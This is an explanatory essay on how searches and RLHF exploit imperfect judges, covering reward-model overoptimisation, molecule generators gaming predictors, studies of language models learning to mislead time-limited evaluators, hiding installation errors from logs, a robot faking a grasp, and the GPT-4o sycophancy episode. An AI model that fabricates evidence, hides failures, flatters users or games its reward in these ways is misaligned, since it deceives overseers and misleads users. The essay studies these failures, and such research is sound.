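A search exploits its judge when its results score higher because of the judge's biases and not because they are really better. Nobody has to intend this, since picking the highest-scoring of many candidates is enough to produce it. Repeating an experiment can expose a result that won by luck, but if the result won because the judge is biased in its favour, the same judge will probably favour it again.

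### What picking the best does

Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score for each candidate is

judged quality = true quality + bias,

where the bias differs from candidate to candidate, is independent of quality, and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Independent variances add, so judged quality has a variance of 1 + s². True quality supplies 1 of this, so on average it accounts for a share of 1 / (1 + s²) of a candidate's lead over the rest.

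The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. For the candidate with the highest judged quality, the averages are therefore

judged quality = 2.51 × √(1 + s²) and true quality = 2.51 / √(1 + s²).

A larger bias s raises the winner's judged quality but lowers its true quality. A perfect judge would have found a candidate with a true quality of 2.51. If s = 1, the winner has a judged quality of 3.55 and a true quality of 1.77. If s = 3, its judged quality is 7.93 and its true quality is 0.79.

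With 10,000 candidates, 2.51 becomes 3.85. For s = 3, judged quality rises to 12.2 and true quality to 1.22. The scores now overstate true quality by about 11, up from about 7, but true quality has still increased. As long as the bias is independent of quality and both follow bell curves, picking the candidate judged best is better than picking at random, and more candidates help.

### When picking the best does harm

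Now suppose that quality and bias have a correlation r. The true quality of the best of 100 becomes

2.51 × (1 + rs) / √(1 + s² + 2rs).

If rs is below −1, this is negative, and the winner is worse on average than a candidate picked at random. Because rs is the average change in bias for each extra unit of quality, a candidate that is one unit better then typically loses more than one unit of bias, so the judge gives better candidates lower scores.

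With s = 3 and r = −0.5, each extra unit of quality comes with 1.5 units less bias, so the score falls by half a unit. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has a score of 6.6 and a true quality of about −0.47. With 10,000 candidates, true quality falls to −0.73.

A negative correlation is plausible whenever candidates must trade quality against appearance. For example, a writer with one hour can spend it checking facts or polishing sentences, and a judge who notices only the sentences will prefer the draft with more mistakes. But a correlation cannot be lower than −1, so in this model selection does harm only if s is greater than 1, meaning the bias varies more than quality does. This may become more likely late in a search, when the remaining candidates are almost equally good and differ mainly in how they appear to the judge.

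### Rare but enormous errors

Selection can also fail when the bias is uncorrelated with quality but occasionally enormous. Suppose a judge scores 999 candidates in 1,000 correctly, but the remaining one contains a trick that adds 20 units to its score. Candidates with the trick are no better or worse than others on average. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a true quality of about 2.3, because usually none of the 100 contains the trick. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has a true quality of only about 1.4, because at least one probably does. With 10,000 candidates, true quality recovers slightly, to 1.5, because about ten contain the trick and the judge picks the best of those.

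That small recovery happens because every trick in the example is worth the same. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors with no upper limit. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, independent of quality and much more prone to extremes than quality is, average true quality returns to its starting value as selection gets stricter. This is because a very high score is almost always due to a huge error. If the error instead has sufficiently light tails, like a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, average true quality rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

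Kwa and colleagues also show that the penalty in RLHF for moving away from the starting model may not help against heavy-tailed errors. The penalty typically uses the KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. Suppose the starting model gives one answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer 1,000 units above average. If training raises its frequency to 1%, the average reward goes up by 10 units, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, so the penalty is small. If rewards followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a divergence that small could raise the average by at most √(2 × 0.08), or 0.4. The overall quality of the answers has hardly changed, since 99% of them are the same as before.

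This shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two fairly small open reward models gave to random strings and to a language model's answers. The answers' scores looked roughly like a bell curve, and the random strings' scores gave no clear evidence of heavy tails. A targeted search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores. So heavy tails are probably not the main problem for reward models like these, although a stronger search might find more extreme scores.

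Even if a judge's errors have light tails and zero correlation with quality, she can pick worse candidates when she becomes more selective. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the judge scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on candidates whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. With a passing score of 1, the candidates that pass have an average quality of about 0.74. With a passing score of 3, the average falls to about 0.34, because most of those that pass are now mediocre candidates whose errors raised their scores. Kwa and colleagues say the average approaches 0 as the passing score keeps rising, but it approaches 1, the highest quality at which the judge still makes errors. This correction doesn't affect the drop between passing scores of 1 and 3.

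### Over-optimizing a reward model

The classic measurements of this effect come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people about every answer was too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then selected answers that a proxy scored highly, or trained a model to produce them, and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

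The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd).

When they trained the language model with reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

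Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly errors offset that rise. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also held for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

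If the proxies' errors had been normal and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising, as in the derivation above. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. They suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that answers the proxy overrates tend to be poor ones.

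Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score than a smaller one and gained less, but both models' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

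Their formula also suggests how much it helps to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy along the way. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh proxy, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k.

Each doubling of the number of stages therefore helps by the same amount, assuming that α and β stay the same at each stage and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

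The experiment treats the gold model's preferences as true quality, so it measures how training exploits the difference between a stand-in and its judge, but not the difference between the judge and what is actually good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose results that only appear to match what they want. Real quality could therefore peak earlier than the gold score.

### What later work has changed

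Some later methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods well, with another language model, GPT-4, judging quality. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a separate reward model, and correcting for answer length didn't eliminate it.

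Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a judge with 70 billion parameters, and then selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With M comparisons, the peak score grew roughly as

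a + b√(log M),

where a and b are constants. Under this rule, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The rule still fitted well when the judge's choices were noisy enough to reverse about a third of the labels. A curve in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Aouad and colleagues explain the rule with a model much like the one at the start of this section, in which quality follows a bell curve and the comparisons help to pick out the best answers. They prove that in this model the gain cannot exceed a limit set by the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who collects more comparisons can therefore benefit from moving further from the starting model, but only a little further. These results again concern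 a model used in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work.

Larger models and better rewards have reduced exploitation of the judge, also called reward hacking, but have not ended it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lowest rate of reward hacking was 11.9%, which came from combining the largest model tested (32 billion parameters) with an improved reward and clean data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that more reasoning before scoring does not necessarily make a judge model harder to exploit.

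*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues almost any objective defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount leads to good outcomes. This resembles the peak in the measured curves, though the theorem's relevance depends on how realistic its conditions are.

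### Molecules that only score well

Drug designers have a similar problem when a computer generates molecules to score well on a model that predicts their properties. Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, trained a model on just 240 molecules to predict whether a molecule is active against the protein DRD2. The generator was also meant to produce drug-like molecules without a side effect on the heart. A separate model, called the oracle, took the place of laboratory tests.

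Without human feedback, the 500 molecules with the best overall scores had an average predicted activity of 0.93, but their average oracle score was only 0.50. Three chemists then each judged 150 generated molecules in three rounds, using a slider to show how much they agreed that a molecule was active. The researchers retrained the predictor on these answers and continued generating molecules with the new version.

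| Feedback from | Predicted activity | Activity according to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Chemist 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Chemist 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Chemist 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Feedback from all three chemists narrowed the gap. For the first two, this was mostly because the predictions became less optimistic, and the molecules hardly improved by the oracle's standard. Only the third chemist's feedback led to clearly better molecules.

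The first two chemists had answered a different question. The question on the screen was how much they would "prioritize" a molecule as a DRD2 binder, and the first chemist took this to mean how promising it was as a starting point for a drug. Their feedback did produce molecules that were easier to make. For the third chemist, Nahal and colleagues reworded the question to be about the prediction itself. That chemist also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the clearer question.

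The chemists were all co-authors and judged molecules one at a time instead of in pairs. The third relied partly on known active molecules, which the screen displayed for comparison, so a program that measured similarity to those molecules might have made some of the same corrections. Since the oracle is also a model, the study doesn't show that any of the molecules would work in a laboratory.

A gap between predicted and control scores does not prove that the generator exploited the predictor's errors. Renz and colleagues trained two predictors on different halves of the same data and had generators optimize the score from one of them. The score from the other, which served as the control, lagged far behind, and they concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the first predictor. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) re-examined this experiment in *Explaining and avoiding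 failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

Langevin and colleagues compared the two predictors on molecules that neither had been trained on and that no generator had optimized. For the protein EGFR, the molecules that scored highest on the first predictor, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the second. The predictors therefore disagreed before any generator was involved. On new tasks where the predictors agreed better from the start, the generators did not produce this gap.

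We would expect this from the derivation, since selecting by a score with independent errors creates a gap even when no candidate is unusual. It still counts as exploitation of the judge in the sense used here, because part of the judged gain isn't real. But if the predictor is unreliable even on ordinary molecules, it needs better data, and restraining the generator will not be enough.

Restricting the search does help when the generator would otherwise move far from its predictors' training data. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), a generator designed molecules to act against EGFR, using three predicted properties. Without limits, it reached high predicted values with molecules very unlike known EGFR drugs. The researchers then gave a score of zero to any molecule that was not similar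 enough to each predictor's training data. The generator still reached high predicted values, and its molecules now shared a characteristic structure with known drugs. One was an approved drug that the researchers had removed from the training data. This is encouraging, but such a limit would also exclude a good drug of an entirely new kind.

### A large search that worked

Searching more candidates can improve results even when the judge is imperfect. One such judge is a docking model, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds to its target. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. Molecules from the larger library had better docking scores and were also more potent in laboratory tests. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the team tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. But it fits the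 case in which the score is informative and its errors are neither enormous nor strongly tied to low quality.

The review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* warns that larger libraries are also more likely to contain molecules that score well because of weaknesses in the docking score. A library's molecules are fixed before the program scores them, whereas a generator can keep changing a molecule as long as the score improves. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* gives the example of adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, which raises the docking score but makes the molecule harder to produce and less able to pass through membranes.

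### What raises the risk

The plasma search on C-2U differed from a molecule generator and from RLHF in four ways that affect how easily a search can exploit its judge.

| | Plasma search | Molecule generator | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 150 shots | About 150,000 molecules before the first chemist's answer | As many answers as the developer can afford to score |
| Judge of each candidate | An expert | A predictor trained on 240 molecules | A reward model |
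| Can a candidate affect how it is presented? | Hardly | Only through its structure | Yes, because the answer is what the judge reads |
| Outcome check | Energy readings after every shot | Laboratory tests, usually slow and expensive | Only for some tasks |

If errors follow a bell curve, the number of candidates has a modest effect, since the best of 150,000 is only about 1.7 times as far above the average as the best of 150. The number matters much more if errors are rare and enormous. A trick that occurs once in 1,000 candidates has about a 14% chance of turning up among 150, but is practically certain to turn up among 150,000. The plasma search had few candidates, which limited this risk, but each shot started from the last one the expert had accepted. A consistent bias in the expert's taste could therefore have moved the search a little further in the wrong direction with every accepted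 step.

A reward model trained to imitate human judges adds its own errors to theirs, and its errors may be stranger. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model gave high scores to answers that contained apologies. A person would probably notice the problem after several needless apologies, but a fixed reward model keeps giving them high scores. Reward models are also easy to query, so developers who use one tend to have many more candidates than they would with human judges.

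When candidates can affect how they are presented, the search can improve the presentation instead of the result. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. On C-2U, by contrast, the random steps changed the plasma, and the expert saw it through instruments that the search did not control. A language model's answer is both the work and its presentation, so training can teach the model to mislead its evaluators without improving the work.

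Checking outcomes reduces the damage from all of this, even if there is only time to check a few candidates. In the case with 100 candidates and an independent bias of s = 3, the top-scoring candidate had a true quality of 0.79. Measuring the true quality of the ten highest-scoring candidates and keeping the best gives about 2.0. Measuring ten candidates picked at random would give 1.54, so the biased judge is still useful for drawing up the shortlist.

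With r = −0.5, the same ten measurements raise the winner's true quality from −0.47 to about 1.2. A random shortlist would give 1.54, so using the judge now does harm. Comparing the two shortlists would reveal this, but someone who saw only the judge's scores would miss it, because the winner's judged quality of 6.6 looks excellent.

None of these studies varied the four factors one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most. The cannabinoid search had billions of candidates and a computer program as its judge, and still found potent molecules. But its candidates were fixed in advance, and the team tested the most promising ones in a laboratory.

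## What happens when AI is trained on the approval of people who cannot check its work?

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons. The researchers, who judged the comparisons themselves, did not need to know how the robot should move its joints, because they could see whether it turned over and landed upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The team still managed to write a reward function by hand in two hours, and a robot trained on it also did backflips, though less elegant ones.

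The same post describes a robot whose task was to grasp objects. The judges watched it through a camera, and the robot learned to move its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges estimate depth.

From that angle a real grasp and a fake one looked alike, so the judges rewarded both, and the fake was presumably easier to learn. The white lines worked because they supplied information the picture lacked, and the team could add them because it knew what was missing. When people judge a long argument or a large program, there may be nobody who knows what they are missing.

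### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect in language models. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because readers without a time limit had already determined the correct answers to the questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

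The evaluators had much less time. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For each task, the researchers tested both versions of the model on the same 250 questions or problems.

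Wen and colleagues trained the model to answer questions in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of answers in this task, and the other from chatbot users' choices between pairs of answers. For programs, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Of the three rewards, only the one based on chatbot users' choices came from pairwise comparisons.

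| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments from this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct in any of these cases, but the evaluators approved more of them, and in particular more of the wrong ones.

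The first row is worse than it looks. A verdict counted as wrong if the evaluator approved a wrong answer or failed to approve a correct one. If half the answers are wrong, then

error rate = 50% + ½ × (share of wrong answers approved − share of correct answers approved).

An error rate of 58.5% therefore means that the evaluators approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than correct ones, so their approval had become evidence that an answer was wrong. The gap would be exactly 17 points if half the answers were wrong, but the share was only roughly half.

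After RLHF, the model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended its wrong answers more consistently. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear structure made the error easy to find. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes.

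Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for correct outputs only. Correctness improved, and the evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The problem was also hard to detect. A classifier that read the model's internal activations did little better than guessing at identifying wrong programs, although it worked very well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

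The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The evaluators also judged outputs one at a time, so the study does not show how they would have chosen between two outputs.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection, to the training itself, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for matching the passage. During training, the language model received only the beginning of each passage, which by another language model's estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues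 repeated the training, the resulting model gave the same letter almost every time, whatever the question.

A more realistic version of the experiment used a newer model, Llama 3.1, prompted it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. With the reward based on chatbot users' choices, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened passages, and a reward model given no passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from giving both models the full passages. But even without them, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so part of the original pattern may have depended on the older model or its prompts.

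Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we do not know whether people would find the remaining mistakes more convincing than those made before training. But a rough calculation limits how many wrong answers they could approve. In the original study, about half the answers were wrong after RLHF, and with this reward the evaluators approved 70% of those, so about 35% of all answers were both wrong and approved. At 72% accuracy, only 28% of answers are wrong, so evaluators would approve fewer wrong answers even if they approved all of them.

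The objection is weaker for programs. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

That version also contains a reply from the original researchers. They point out that many developers shorten inputs to save computation, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer. Many real judges do face this limit, but the evaluators in the study had the passage, and the original paper did not mention that the reward model lacked it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models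 misleading, but better evidence about what happens when the judge cannot see the relevant facts, which is the situation that matters for work beyond the overseers' understanding.

### Hiding faults and showing off

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what training rewards when judges see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI system installs software and the judge sees only the log, a text record of what the system did. The system can let error messages appear in the log or suppress them.

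Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10 and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A failure with a hidden error is worth −7, because the user does not know that anything needs repair. Not trying is worth 0. A success looks the same in the log either way, but an empty log could mean that the system hid an error or that it never tried. If the judge puts the chance of a hidden error at 20%, she values an empty log at

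0.2 × (−7) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.4.

She values a visible error at −5, so she prefers the empty log. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks it about 97% of the time, although the hidden failure is really the worse of the two. If half of all installations succeed, the averages are:

| What the system does with errors | True value | Value according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shows them | 2.5 | 2.5 |
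| Hides them | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Training on the judge's comparisons therefore teaches the system to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. She would prefer visible errors only if she thought the chance of a hidden error was above 71%. If she knew that this system always tries and always hides its failures, she would value an empty log at −7 and the incentive to hide errors would disappear, but judges rarely know a system that well.

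A judge's suspicion can also distort training. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 10, no attempt is worth 0, and success normally leaves the log empty. When the judge sees an empty log, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the system succeeded and a 20% chance that it made no attempt, so she values the result at 8. If the system prints a long report proving its success, she subtracts 1 for the time spent reading and values the result at 9. Training then favours the report, even though a silent success is worth 10. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

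Their general result says that at least one of these problems must appear whenever training on such feedback favours a system that is not truly the best over one that is. The reason is simple. For any system, on average,

judged value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

If a judge rates one system above another whose true value is higher, the judge must overestimate the worse system more than the better one (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification).

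The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, judges who choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and events that look the same to the judge every time they occur. It describes what the feedback rewards, so it does not show that training will produce the hidden-error strategy in practice. It also leaves out the danger posed by a language model that writes its own progress report, because it assumes that the system cannot tell the judge what happened.

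If developers knew what judges believe, they could sometimes correct for the judges' limited view. In four small simulations, standard training never chose the best action. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs chose it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the other simulation, the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine what the judge wanted.

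### The GPT-4o update

Judges can also see an entire answer without knowing whether it is good for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. On 27 April the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect, and on 28 April it began to restore the earlier version.

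OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

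Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this amplification formally, and a small example shows how strong it can be. If β is the weight of the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose users prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.2, and the starting model gives the two equally often. With β = 0.1, training raises the odds of the agreeable answer to about 7.4 to 1, so a slight preference in the ratings leads the model to give that answer 88% of the time.

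Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on outcomes because, like the new reward, it mostly measured whether users liked the answers. The testers' unease was vague, but it depended less on user ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can tell at once whether encouragement to quit her job is pleasant to read, but she may need a year to find out whether it was good advice.

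Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI replies in effect that the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both could be right, because a complaint often points to a specific fault, while praise may mean only that the answer was pleasant.

Higher ratings can also come with other kinds of misleading language. In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top rating after RLHF, but the model used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

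### How persuasive have models become?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policies in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a scale from 0 to 100. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral conversation, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

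Much of this advantage seems to come from how much information the AI gave. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Persuading people differs from misleading an evaluator. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and donations, which have no correct answers to check against, and a person may change her mind for good reasons. Unlike the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, the participants were not looking for errors or being paid to find them. The AI systems were also instructed to persuade, so the experiments show what models can do when asked, not what RLHF unintentionally teaches them.

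Still, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, which is worrying for evaluation. False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Anyone trying to check 37 claims during a typical 14-minute conversation would have had about 23 seconds for each. An evaluator with a strict time limit would face a similar problem with a dense answer.

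The effects mostly faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading matters for elections and charities, but it helps little in training, because judges usually record their choice soon after reading, when the effect is strongest.

A persuasive model may not recognise its own falsehoods either. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models to persuade and collected invented claims from different stages of training. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, but the models grew worse at recognising them when asked. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model to admit that it made something up, even if it is not trying to hide anything.

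### Where approval was enough

Preference training has worked well where judges could see what mattered, even if they did not know how to achieve it. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had scoring formulas, which they hid from the learning system. For most tasks, the judges were contractors who did not know the algorithm and had only brief instructions, such as "prefer the robot that moved further to the right". With 700 comparisons, their feedback was typically only slightly less effective than feedback calculated from the formula. On a task with a four-legged robot, the contractors' feedback was more effective, apparently because they were told to favour robots that stood upright.

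The researchers could check this success against the formulas, independently of the judges' opinion. But they had first removed a penalty for using large forces at the joints, because the judges could not see those forces. This made the test fair, but it limited the goals to visible ones. A robot that strained its joints to move faster would have lost nothing in the judges' opinion or the final score.

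The method did less well in the video game Qbert, where a system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds were confusing. The method could also fail when the comparisons came only from the start of training. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, one system trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. New comparisons would have let the judge see the rallies and rate them lower.

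The corrected question-answering experiment is a more recent success and is closer to the work language models do. Its reward model was trained on the votes of chatbot users, who had judged answers to their own questions but none about these passages. Once the reward model could read the passages, it helped raise accuracy to 72%. The users did not have to know the right answers, because each passage contained the evidence the reward model needed to tell a sound argument from an invented one.

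## Which laboratory practices could make such feedback more reliable for AI?

Giving the reward model the full passages made its feedback far more useful, even though the people whose votes had trained it were no better at judging. Laboratories also learn from fallible judges by repeating old cases, letting judges abstain, checking stand-ins, refusing dangerous settings and measuring results. AI developers can copy all of these practices, but most work less well when nobody can find out the right answer.

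### Repeating old cases

The physicists on C-2U repeated their best shots, and Google's bakers compared new cookies with a control. An AI developer can check for drift in a similar way by including in each new batch pairs that people have already judged.

When the judge is a model, the developer can also show it the same pair in the opposite order. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* with pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Reversing the order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models that changed most also tended to agree least with experienced researchers, even after averaging each model's scores across both orders, so inconsistency between orders is a useful warning sign.

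Consistency tests are less informative, because a judge who always prefers the longer answer will pass all of them. Developers can catch this bias with reference pairs in which the longer answer contains a known mistake. But these pairs have to come from problems somebody has already solved, and a judge who does well on those problems may still fail on harder ones.

### Letting judges answer "I don't know"

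A judge who must choose between two answers she doesn't understand can only add a guess to the training data. The comparison of six interfaces showed that people use an "I don't know" option when they have one.

The closest evidence from AI research comes from how Baig and colleagues collected their labels. Ten researchers scored proposals and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues in another pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Discussion and confidence ratings both seem to have mattered, since agreement was 59% for strong-confidence preferences before discussion and 49% for preferences at all confidence levels after discussion.

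Filtering of this kind discards a lot of data. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion came with strong confidence, so a developer would have to collect more than five comparisons for each one it kept. The comparisons kept are also likely to be the easier ones, which leaves the reward model with little training data on the harder ones. It would therefore help to treat "I don't know" as a request for a longer review or a test instead of dropping the pair. Even then, abstention offers little protection against persuasive mistakes, because an evaluator who believes a wrong answer has no reason to abstain.

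### Auditing a stand-in on unfamiliar cases

The expert at the microscope had to correct her stand-in most often when unfamiliar spectra appeared. A reward model also needs auditing, and checking a random sample of its scores may not be enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it misjudges 2% of familiar answers and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and that 5% of answers are unfamiliar. A random sample will show an error rate of about 3.4%. But training may favour unfamiliar answers because the reward model overrates some of them. If they grow to half of all answers, the error rate rises to 16%. An audit that deliberately picked unfamiliar answers would have revealed their 30% error rate at the start.

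In the proposal benchmark, an average hid a weakness. According to Baig and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with researchers on 60% of all 92 pairs and on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. These figures imply that it agreed on only about 23% of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

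Someone still has to judge the audited cases correctly. The microscope expert could judge a new spectrum by looking at it, but an auditor who cannot follow a proof is no better able to judge it than the reward model is.

### A veto that no score can outweigh

On C-2U, the expert could reject a shot with excellent plasma if its settings might damage the machine. A penalty in a reward function is weaker than this veto, because training will still favour a dangerous action that loses 10 points if it gains 11 elsewhere.

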